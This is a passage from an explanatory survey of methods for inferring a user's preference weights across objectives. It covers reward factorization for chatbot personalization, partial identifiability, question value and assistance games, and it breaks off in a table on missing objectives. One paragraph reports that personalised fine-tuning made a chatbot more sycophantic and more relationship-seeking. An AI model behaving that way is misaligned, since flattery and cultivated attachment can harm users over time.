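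A program generated the teacher's answers from the true rewards, so these results don't show that people could give them. A person would have to say which call they would prefer if brevity had a weight of 0.7 and success 0.3, which may be harder than giving a score. One-hot weights, which put all the weight on one objective, lead to more natural questions, such as which of two calls was more courteous. Mu and colleagues prove that, with perfect answers, such questions are enough to find the whole Pareto frontier, including any non-convex parts. The answers don't show how much brevity the user would give up for courtesy, so the agent would still have to infer w.

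*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers who want different things. In the paper's example, ordinary operators could judge whether a robot has placed an object correctly, while experts judge the long-term wear on its parts. The agent learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and treats these rewards as its objectives. In four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer, it came closer than rival methods to an agent that knew the true rewards. LEMUR models each teacher as a fixed set of weights on hidden rewards. It produces a range of policies for people to choose from, and does not learn from feedback how much each teacher should count.

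### When the user's time is short

How long comparisons take depends mostly on what the user has to look at. At the speed of the participants in the job study, seven comparisons take about half a minute, but each job offer consisted of only three facts. If calls last a minute each, listening to 100 of them takes more than an hour and a half. An agent that knows its policies' averages should therefore state them in a sentence, as in the offers of extra turns for extra success.

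Scores keep their advantage only if they are accurate. If the caller's ratings have errors of 2, one successful eight-turn call leaves an error of about 0.07 in b, roughly the same as two error-free comparisons would. Another advantage of scores is that the caller can rate a call they have just made without considering an alternative.

Demonstrations make the most sense when the user already does the task and the agent can learn from existing records. They are less suitable for a caller, because a caller has no reason to do the assistant's job.

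An instruction is a good way to start because the agent can use it to narrow the range before asking for comparisons. An instruction that limited b to a range of 0.25 would save two of the seven comparisons. With five objectives, four weights are unknown, so narrowing each by the same amount would save about eight comparisons.

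## Inferring weights for users of language models

The designers of the booking line could list what a good call achieves, but a chatbot answers questions of every kind, and nobody has a complete list of what makes its replies good. In the standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick which of two replies they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. One reward model serves everyone, which is a problem when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one reply and 49 per cent prefer the other, so a chatbot that always gives the more popular reply disappoints nearly half of them.

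Training a separate reward model for each user would require far more answers than most users would give. Low-rank methods instead learn a few base rewards from many people's choices, then model each person's reward for a reply as a weighted sum of its base scores. The base rewards replace the listed objectives, and the agent estimates only the weights for a new user.

### How PReF works

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies, and each entry records which reply the person chose. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns, gives each person a short list of coefficients and each pair a short list of scores. The researchers train a network to produce these scores from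 the text, so it can also score new replies. They then adjust the network and the coefficients together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for formality, and a user's coefficients are 2 and 1. If one reply scores a unit higher on brevity and a unit lower on formality than another, its reward is higher by 1, and the user picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. PReF's coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one. Doubling this user's coefficients to 4 and 2 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the probability to 88 per cent, so their size reflects how consistently the user chooses.

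For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed. PReF picks each question with the help of a matrix much like the V used in regression:

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

Here d is the difference between the two replies' base scores, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first reply, and β is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. An answer that PReF could have predicted with 95 per cent confidence counts a fifth as much as one it could have predicted with only 50 per cent confidence. PReF finds the direction in which H is smallest and generates two replies that differ in that direction. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in length, the next two replies will be about equally long but differ in formality.

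After each answer, PReF re-estimates the coefficients by logistic regression, choosing the values that make all the answers so far most probable, subject to the penalty. It can then steer the chatbot in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the chatbot writes several replies and PReF picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The chatbot's parameters don't change, so a single model can serve everyone.

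### Results with simulated users

Most of the evidence for PReF comes from users simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The main data set has 84 of these users, each of whom prefers two traits, such as concise and formal, from seven opposing pairs. After five answers from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a shared reward model did. Fifteen carefully chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

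The claim that PReF needs up to 30 times fewer answers than standard training comes from a figure caption, while the paper's text gives the ratio as 25. Both ratios compare PReF with a reward model trained only on one user's answers, which needed more than 500 of them. They don't apply to a shared reward model, which needs no answers from the new user.

These simulated users suit the method unusually well. The researchers told GPT-4o which two traits to prefer and used the same traits to write the replies, so a few base rewards can capture almost everything about each user.

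Barreto and colleagues independently developed the same kind of model. They tested it on 500 new simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as length. With ten answers from each user, it predicted about 70 per cent of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than chance, though current models might do better. They also tried estimating weights over features taken from a reward model trained without data on who made which choice. This did no better than the shared model, evidently because averaging over people had removed the differences between them.

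Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population. Part of this bound shrinks towards zero only as the number of raters grows, however many answers each one gives. A developer should therefore usually recruit more people instead of asking the same people more questions, although each person still has to answer enough questions to reveal their weights.

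Performance on new users can be fragile even in simulation. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used weights that are non-negative and sum to one, as on the booking line. With nine answers from each new user in a very diverse simulated population, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of choices, against 86.4 per cent for a shared model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a different underlying model. The shared model scored 90.5 per cent on new users, ahead of LoRe at 88.6 and PReF at 81.1. PReF had scored 94.4 per cent on the users in its training data, so its base rewards fitted those users much better than new ones. The users' answers were fixed in advance, so PReF could not benefit from choosing its own questions.

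The most recent test is in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 answer study questions in six teaching styles while GPT-6 Luna played students with hidden preferences. Each student asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each. The method starts with no data and uses earlier students' choices to form an initial guess about each new student's preferences. It removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable regret from showing random styles, a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student could have removed. Two of the researchers checked 204 of GPT-6 Luna's choices. Each agreed with it on about 74 per cent and with the other researcher on 70 per cent, though they were also guessing what a fictional student would want.

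### Results with people

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The paper reports 28 volunteers in the main text and 25 in the appendix. Each volunteer chose between two replies to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to learn the volunteer's coefficients. In the other 15, one reply was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised revision of it. To produce the revision, GPT-4o rewrote the default with many random combinations of traits, and PReF picked the version with the highest estimated reward. Volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6).

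The result shows that the whole procedure improved replies for this group, but not that each person's own weights were responsible. If most of the volunteers liked livelier replies, for example, revisions chosen with one set of weights for everyone might have won just as often. To find out, the researchers could have also tested revisions chosen with the group's average weights or with another volunteer's.

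Larger data sets allow a comparison with a shared model. In one, 40 paid annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Another, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly for people outside its training data. The last column gives the results for the new method in each 2026 paper, including *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

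| Data | Tested by | Shared model | LoRe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Reddit | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Reddit | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM did not hold up in either retest, but its small lead on Reddit did. This may be because Bose and colleagues had 50 choices from each new Reddit annotator and only about four from each new PRISM participant.

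Both 2026 methods are designed to make better use of a few answers. Cai and colleagues learn a common starting point for the weights, chosen so that one small adjustment is enough to fit them to most users. Lee and colleagues estimate a distribution over each user's preferences, which is wider for someone who has given three answers than for someone equally consistent who has given 19. On PRISM, these methods beat the shared model by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

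Predicting old choices is also easier to test than writing better replies, because the people in a stored data set can't judge new replies. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, therefore invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One was the generic model, one had a description of the participant in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's choices, and one was fine-tuned with a personal code for each participant. That code is a weighted sum of shared components, as in the low-rank methods, but it is fed directly into the chatbot instead of defining a reward.

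People preferred both fine-tuned versions to the other two. Fine-tuning with personal weights did only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's choices, although some participants' tastes may have changed in two years. Fine-tuning also made the chatbot more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants favored this in short conversations, but it could harm them over time.

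Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the four versions much as people did, but it matched individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models tried to predict what users would like in personalised research reports and did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to compare methods on average, but they are weak evidence that a method has found a particular person's weights. PReF's results after five answers would need to show that it had found them.

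### When the user supplies the weights

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, in which the user describes the objectives in words and gives a starting weight for each. The method adjusts these weights while the chatbot is writing, so that the response doesn't satisfy one objective and neglect another. It does not infer the weights.

MATO needs no separate reward models. For each objective, it measures how much more probable the text so far becomes when the chatbot has an instruction to follow that objective. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by a constant, is the objective's running score Rₖ. Before each new word or part of a word, MATO resets the weights:

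new wₖ is proportional to starting wₖ × exp(−Rₖ/τ)

An objective with a low running score gains weight, and τ controls how far the weights can move. Suppose a user gives conciseness a weight of 0.7 and friendliness 0.3, and halfway through the reply the running scores are 2 for conciseness and 1 for friendliness. With τ = 1, the weights become 0.46 and 0.54. With τ = 10, they change only slightly, to 0.68 and 0.32.

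The new weights add no information about the user, because they depend only on the starting weights and the draft. With a small τ, they can reverse the user's stated priorities, as they do here.

In the main test, each question came with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o judged the replies. With Qwen3-8B, MATO satisfied all four preferences in 75 per cent of replies. Listing the preferences in the prompt achieved 70 per cent, and the best rival method achieved 74 per cent. Luo and colleagues did not test whether people preferred the results.

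### What the base rewards mean

Users write MATO's objectives, so the objectives have a meaning from the start, but base rewards learned from a crowd have no names. So Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the replies at the two extremes of each main direction in the base scores and asked it to describe the difference. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. With real users, researchers would have no such list to check the labels against.

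The coefficients are also hard to interpret because different sets of base rewards can make the same predictions. The user with 2 on brevity and 1 on formality could equally have 1.5 on "brevity plus formality" and 0.5 on "brevity minus formality". PReF penalizes large coefficients, but this doesn't make one set of base rewards the true one. A coefficient therefore describes a user only relative to a particular set of base rewards, and may change if the developers retrain them.

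Base rewards can also merge preferences that usually occur together. If everyone in the crowd who likes short replies also likes informal ones, a model can fit the training data without separating the two preferences. Cai and colleagues found that two base rewards worked about as well as larger numbers. People probably differ in more than two ways, so the more likely explanation is that a few choices from each person can't reveal the other differences.

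### Users unlike the crowd

A new user doesn't have to resemble any one person in the training data. Someone who wants short, formal replies is easy to represent if brevity and formality have separate base rewards, even if nobody in the training data wanted both. But if nobody's choices depended on whether a reply cited its sources, there may be no base reward for citations, and then no weights can represent a user who cares about them. Some volunteers in PReF's human study were close to indifferent between the two replies, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of traits they used left out what those volunteers cared about.

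Constraints on the weights also limit which preferences a method can learn. If every base reward ranks a polite reply above a blunt one, every sum with non-negative weights will too. LoRe requires non-negative weights, so it could never learn that a user prefers the blunt reply, whereas PReF could use negative coefficients to represent that preference. Methods that start from the crowd's typical weights have a milder version of this problem, since an unusual user has to give more answers to move the estimate away from those weights.

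It is hard to tell how often this happens. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only about 38 per cent of choices for the tenth of new users it served worst, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving extra weight to poorly predicted users during training had raised the figure by less than one point. But some users will look badly served just by chance. If each person had ten test choices and the method were right 65 per cent of the time for everyone, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37 per cent.

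A chatbot could look for such users by predicting each answer before the user gives it, but a short session provides little evidence. A method that is right 65 per cent of the time would predict about ten of 15 choices correctly, and guessing would get at least ten right 15 per cent of the time.

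## When several sets of weights fit the same evidence

Several sets of weights may explain the evidence equally well, even when the user fits the model perfectly. Suppose a delivery service measures speed and economy in points and has three policies. Fast returns (10, 0), Balanced returns (6, 6) and Cheap returns (0, 10). If the user's weights are x on speed and 1 − x on economy, Fast scores 10x, Balanced scores 6 and Cheap scores 10(1 − x), so Balanced is the best policy for every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

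An agent that believes x is 0.42 still makes the best choice for a user whose x is 0.58 while Balanced is available. If the service then drops Balanced, the agent expects 5.8 from Cheap and 4.2 from Fast, so it picks Cheap. This user gets only 4.2 from Cheap and would have got 5.8 from Fast.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

The 2019 search by Yang and colleagues judges a set of weights only by the score of the policy it produces. Every x from 0.4 to 0.6 produces Balanced and scores 6, so the search cannot distinguish between these values. It may also try x = 0.7, run Fast and record a score of 5.8. That score is enough to work out the user's actual x, but the search uses it only to rank Fast below Balanced. Ties between weights that produce the same policy may explain some of the errors in Super Mario.

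Regression uses the score itself. If the agent knows that Fast returned (10, 0) and scored 5.8, it can solve 10x = 5.8 to get a weight of 0.58. The agent needs a run of Fast or Cheap, because Balanced scores 6 for any weights that sum to one.

Behaviour is less informative. A user at 0.58 who always chooses the best policy will choose Balanced every time, and a thousand such choices show only that x is between 0.4 and 0.6. An error-free ranking of all three policies narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.6. To narrow it further, the agent can offer gambles, as Shao and colleagues do. A user at 0.58 is indifferent between Fast and a gamble that gives Balanced 89 per cent of the time and Cheap otherwise. A user at 0.52 is indifferent when the chance of Balanced is only 33 per cent.

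| Evidence from a user with x = 0.58 | Values of x that still fit |
|---|---|
| A score of 6 for Balanced | All |
| Balanced is the user's choice, or has the highest score | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| An error-free ranking of the three policies | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| The exact gamble that is as good as Fast | 0.58 |
| A score of 5.8 for Fast | 0.58 |

A user who makes mistakes can reveal more about their weights than one who doesn't. If choices follow the usual exp(score) model, a user at 0.58 picks Fast over Balanced 45 per cent of the time and a user at 0.52 picks it 31 per cent of the time, so the agent could tell them apart with enough repeated answers. But it has to know how reliable the user is. A user at 0.52 who is only a quarter as sensitive to differences in score would also pick Fast 45 per cent of the time, and the agent would need a second comparison, such as Fast against Cheap, to distinguish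 this user from the one at 0.58.

### Partial identifiability

A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which candidates remain for each common kind of data. Its theorems assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and people who behave exactly as the learner models them. Real people rarely do, so the results describe the best case.

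Under those conditions, the main results are:

- **Best behaviour.** If the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, the data leave every reward function under which exactly the same actions are optimal.
- **Exact scores for whole runs.** These fix the total reward of every run that can occur. They leave open when in the run the reward arrives, and what it would be in situations the agent can never reach.
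- **Preferences between gambles over runs.** These fix the totals up to a change of scale and a constant added to every run.
- **Noisy comparisons of whole runs.** If the errors follow the exponential formula with a known reliability, these fix the totals up to a constant, so they reveal the scale as well. Error-free comparisons never reveal the scale.

The unknown in these theorems is a whole reward function, with a separate number for every possible step. An agent that already knows the vector rewards only has to find the weights, which it can determine from exact scores for enough linearly independent runs.

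The remaining ambiguity does no harm if all the candidate weights lead to the same choice. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most kinds of data if the agent will act in the environment where it learned. They make an exception for error-free comparisons of single runs, which give only the user's ranking of the runs. For example, users with weights of 0.52 and 0.58 both rank Balanced first, Fast second and Cheap third. But they disagree when the agent must choose between Fast and a service that turns out like Balanced 60 per cent of the time and like Cheap otherwise. The user at 0.58 prefers Fast, by 5.80 to 5.28, while the user at 0.52 prefers the unpredictable service, by 5.52 to 5.20.

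The guarantee can disappear completely in a new environment. Suppose the agent has learned the value of every action in one environment, and that rewards may depend on where an action leads. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, you can pick any expected reward for it and some reward function that fits all the old data will give that value. The same is true if the agent has learned only something that can be calculated from the action values, such as the best policy.

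In a delivery example, a fourth service returns (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, so it averages 5 for every user. If roadworks change the probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent, its average becomes 5.64 for a user who puts a weight of 0.58 on the first score and 4.36 for a user who puts 0.42 on it. An agent that had seen only the old average couldn't have predicted either number.

A fixed list of objectives limits how much the user can lose from an error in the weights. If returns on both objectives stay between 0 and 10, an error of Δ in x changes the difference in value between two options by at most 20Δ, so the user can lose no more than that. An agent that knows x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and assumes 0.5 will never lose more than 2 points in a run, whatever the options are. No such limit holds under the theorem, because the reward function there is unrestricted.

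The ambiguity grows again if the agent must learn the objectives too. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two runs are incomparable because each is better in some way. In their model, the answer depends on the sum of the differences across objectives and on how unevenly those differences are spread. With three objectives, a run that is better by (3, 0, 0) gets the same answers as one that is better by (2, 2, −1), because both have the same sum and standard deviation. Assuming sufficiently varied comparisons and rewards that are linear in known features, Drago and colleagues prove that the answers identify the total across objectives. If there are two objectives, the answers identify them separately only up to swapping them and rescaling the conflict between them. With three or more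 objectives that conflict, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers.

### Learning from several environments

One remedy for the lost policy in the delivery example is to observe the user's choice between Fast and Cheap, which would have revealed the agent's mistake. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person's hidden reward function, such as a driver's idea of courtesy, stays the same across tasks. Each task adds its own known reward, such as points for parking.

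Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task. By this standard, only a constant added to the reward of every state is undetectable. A single task can't reveal the reward's scale, but multiple tasks can, because the person has to trade the hidden reward against a task reward of known size. Weights of 0.42 and 0.58 are equivalent while Balanced is available, but not across all tasks.

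How much the agent learns depends on who picks the tasks. If the agent may design any task, it can identify the hidden reward to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). Each demonstration halves the range of possible values, like the offers on the booking line, but the agent moves the threshold by changing the task reward. If it offers only Fast and Cheap and adds k points to Cheap, the user picks Fast when x is above 0.5 + k/20. With many states, the agent can design a task in which one demonstration shows whether each state's hidden reward is above a threshold, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

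Real agents seldom get to design their tasks, and in the second version the tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the agent makes a mistake, meaning that its proposal loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre, and each correction rules out half of what remains. If the reward is linear in d features, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. With ε = 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, the constants in the proof give a limit of 48 mistakes for two features and about 270 for five. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

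This second theorem limits the number of mistakes but does not guarantee that the agent finds the reward. If every task includes Balanced, an agent that believes 0.42 makes no mistakes, receives no corrections and keeps believing 0.42. A long period without complaints is therefore evidence only about the kinds of task that came up in it. The bound also does not limit the harm from each mistake, and one mistake about safety may do more harm than 40 about delivery times.

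When the person shows a single run instead of a whole policy, Amin and colleagues have them take over at the point where the agent went wrong, because a fresh run from the start might never reach that situation. The agent also has to combine several corrections before it updates, so the bound grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of logarithmically in 1/ε.

In a third version, the environment stays fixed and the agent can change only the task rewards. It can identify the hidden reward if the available policies differ enough in every direction. Amin and colleagues measure this with the spread, which is the smallest singular value of the table of returns after subtracting the average return. The spread must be above zero, and the estimate is less accurate when the spread is smaller. They prove that suitable task rewards exist, provided the algorithm breaks ties in the right way.

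For Fast, Balanced and Cheap, the singular values are 10 and about 1.15. The larger value corresponds to trading speed against economy, and the smaller to raising or lowering both weights together. Without Balanced, the smaller value is zero, because Fast and Cheap gain equally when both weights rise. An agent that knows the weights sum to one can still find x, because it already knows that the weights can't rise or fall together.

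### Acting while the weights are uncertain

An agent often has to act before it can tell which weights are correct. Suppose it thinks that x is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average value of a policy with return G is then the average of w · G, which equals (average w) · G. The average x is 0.55, so the agent chooses Balanced, as it would if it were sure that x was 0.55.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove the general result that when a robot has finished learning and now acts alone, its best policy maximises reward for the mean of its belief. The result holds only if the robot will get no further evidence, and it applies to weights because the score is linear in them.

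Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make an agent cautious. In this example the agent chooses Balanced, which looks safe, because the average x, 0.55, happens to fall where Balanced is best. If the agent gives x = 0.9 a probability of 70 per cent, the average rises to 0.69 and the agent switches to Fast, even though a user with x = 0.2 would get only 2 points.

Minimax regret is a more cautious rule. For each policy, the agent finds the largest regret that any of the possible weights would produce, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The agent needs a list of possible weights but not their probabilities.

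| Policy | Value if x = 0.2 | Value if x = 0.9 | Average at 50/50 | Average at 30/70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Cheap | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 8 |

Expected value and minimax regret both choose Balanced when the chances are equal, but they disagree when the chances are 30 and 70 per cent. Minimax regret protects the user if x is 0.2, but it would still choose Balanced if the agent were 99 per cent sure that x was 0.9, even though Fast would then average 8.93. Its choice depends heavily on which unlikely weights the designer leaves on the list. Expected value makes better use of good probabilities, but minimax regret makes more sense if the probabilities are little more than guesses and a bad outcome would be hard to reverse.

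### What a question is worth

If the agent can ask first, uncertainty does affect what it should do. A user at 0.2 would get 8 from Cheap and a user at 0.9 would get 9 from Fast, so an agent that knew which user it had would average 8.5. Without asking, it gets 6. A question that revealed which user it had would therefore add 2.5 points, and the agent should ask it if the burden on the user is less than that.

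*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The value of a question is the expected value of the agent's best choice after hearing the answer, minus the value of its best choice now. A question is worth less when the answer is less reliable. If the user's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent chooses Fast or Cheap based on that answer and averages 7.1, so the question is worth 1.1. At 60 per cent it is worth 0.1. At 55 per cent it is worth nothing, because the agent would choose Balanced whatever the user said.

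This measure differs from the amount the agent would learn. Suppose the agent thinks 0.42 and 0.58 are equally likely. A question that separates them removes all the agent's uncertainty, but is worth nothing while Balanced is available. If Balanced becomes unavailable, the same question is worth 0.8, because the agent can get 5.8 instead of 5. An agent that expects to lose Balanced could wait to ask until that happens. It should ask now if the user may be unavailable later, or if it will have to act before it can get an answer.

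*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and several possible questions. REVOIR simulates the user's answers, estimates how much each would improve its next action, and asks only if the benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences without training. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points.

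An agent may not need to ask a question if the user can correct it afterwards. For example, if asking and correcting each lower the user's score by half a point, and the agent can undo its first choice, then asking whether x is 0.2 or 0.9 gives an average score of 8.0. Trying Fast without asking gives an average of 8.25, because half of users get 9 and the other half correct the choice and end up with 7.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR often acted without asking when users could easily correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

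REVOIR used another language model to simulate users, but Pranav M R and colleagues tested a trained assistant on people. In training, they hid some details from image descriptions and rewarded the assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. The study didn't estimate preference weights, but it shows that an assistant can learn from simulated users which questions are useful to ask real ones.

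### Assistance games

An assistance game makes learning what the user wants part of the agent's task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, define it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and each sees the other's actions. Better information raises the reward for both, so the robot has an incentive to ask questions and the human has an incentive to explain, without anyone having to program these behaviors. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

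The shared reward changes how the human should behave. In the paper's example, a human first makes two items, paperclips or staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the human's weight on paperclips is 0.49, the human gets slightly more immediate reward from making two staples (1.02) than one of each (1.00). But a robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward would conclude from two staples that the weight is below 0.5. It would act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 points at first to gain 4.1 later.

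In the best solution, the human teaches the robot by making one of each whenever the weight is between about 0.45 and 0.55. From a human who isn't teaching, the same action would imply a weight of exactly 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy. A robot that is wrong about whether its user is teaching will misread the evidence.

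Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that teaching demonstrations led to lower regret than ones that simply maximised reward in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each move, which an ordinary user would not.

These games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's knowledge of the reward to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, work before 2025 mostly dealt with about ten possible goals or fewer.

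In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem, a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant sees a person building a house but can't see the plan. It learns to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to decide how to help. A simulated player working alone completed 90 per cent of a house with 245 building actions. With the assistant, the player completed 93 per cent with 179. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert.

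The assistant learns mainly from watching and from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. It could do this only because it was trained with a realistic model of human players. Simulated humans who only maximised reward predicted real people's behaviour poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the standard training of chatbots discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. They propose assistance games as a replacement, but they didn't test this on a chatbot.

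A shared reward doesn't give the agent a reason to learn everything about the user. If Balanced will always be available, an agent that plays the game perfectly has no reason to find out whether x is 0.42 or 0.58. Amin and colleagues point out that the original game takes place in a single environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of identifying the reward. The agent has a reason to distinguish the two values only if its designers include future environments in the game.

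Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that users who share an agent can also have reasons to mislead it. Suppose two people share the delivery service, with speed weights of 0.65 and 0.5, and the agent maximises the sum of their scores. It should choose Balanced, which gives each of them 6. If the first person behaves as though their weight were 0.75, the agent chooses Fast, which gives the first person 6.5 and the second only 5. Fickinger and colleagues explore whether people will be more honest if they have to accept the outcomes of the choices they make while demonstrating.

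### Checking an estimate

To check an estimate, the agent should try it in environments that reward different trade-offs:

1. It lists the weights that still fit the evidence.
2. It finds a set of options about which those weights disagree.
3. It uses its estimate to predict the user's choice or score.
4. It compares the prediction with what the user does.

Offering only Fast and Cheap is enough to show that an agent's estimate of 0.42 is wrong. The agent predicts Cheap, but the user at 0.58 picks Fast, which rules out every value below 0.5. Other options move this dividing line. If the alternative to Fast returns (0, y), the user should pick Fast when x is above y/(10 + y), so (0, 12.2) puts the line at 0.55 and (0, 15) puts it at 0.6. If an estimate of 0.58 passes both of these tests, the only other candidates left are between 0.55 and 0.6. The agent would learn nothing new from tests with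 lines at 0.2 and 0.8, since every remaining candidate would pass.

The options also have to differ by enough for the user to notice. Shao and colleagues describe how nearly identical policies can produce a very wrong estimate. Suppose the user at 0.58 can't detect differences below 0.1 points, and so sees no difference between (6, 6) and (6, 6.1). If the agent takes this as exact equality, it must set the weight on economy to zero and conclude that the user cares only about speed.

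With more objectives, the tests have to vary all of them. Suppose the service adds safety as a third objective, after speed and economy. Weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) agree about every pair of options that are equally safe. An agent could test hundreds of trade-offs between speed and economy without discovering that it had given safety half the weight it should have. One choice between a faster option and a safer one would reveal the difference, provided the two sets of weights favor different options.

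The same check works when nobody knows the true weights, as with the ordinary score in Super Mario. The agent could find the best weights on the first stage, then compare them with other weights on a stage with many more coins or enemies to see whether they still earn the highest score. If the inferred weights score badly and others do well, the estimate is wrong, unless the agent was poorly trained for the inferred weights.

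## When the user's values are not a fixed weighted sum of the listed objectives

Testing an estimate in new environments can reveal the right weights only if such weights exist. The formula score = w · r assumes that the designers listed everything the user cares about, that each unit of an objective always counts the same, that the weights don't change, and that the scores report the user's values accurately. Any of these assumptions can fail, sometimes while the formula still fits every trial run perfectly.

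### Missing objectives

Suppose a user wants a fast assistant but objects to leaks of personal data. They value a run at its speed minus twice its leakage, but the agent measures only speed. In the trials, leakage always happens to be a tenth of speed, so each unit of speed adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the run's value.

| Run | Speed | Leakage | User's score | Agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
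| Second trial | 20 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Third trial | 30 | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| New service | 30 | 30 | −30 | 24 |

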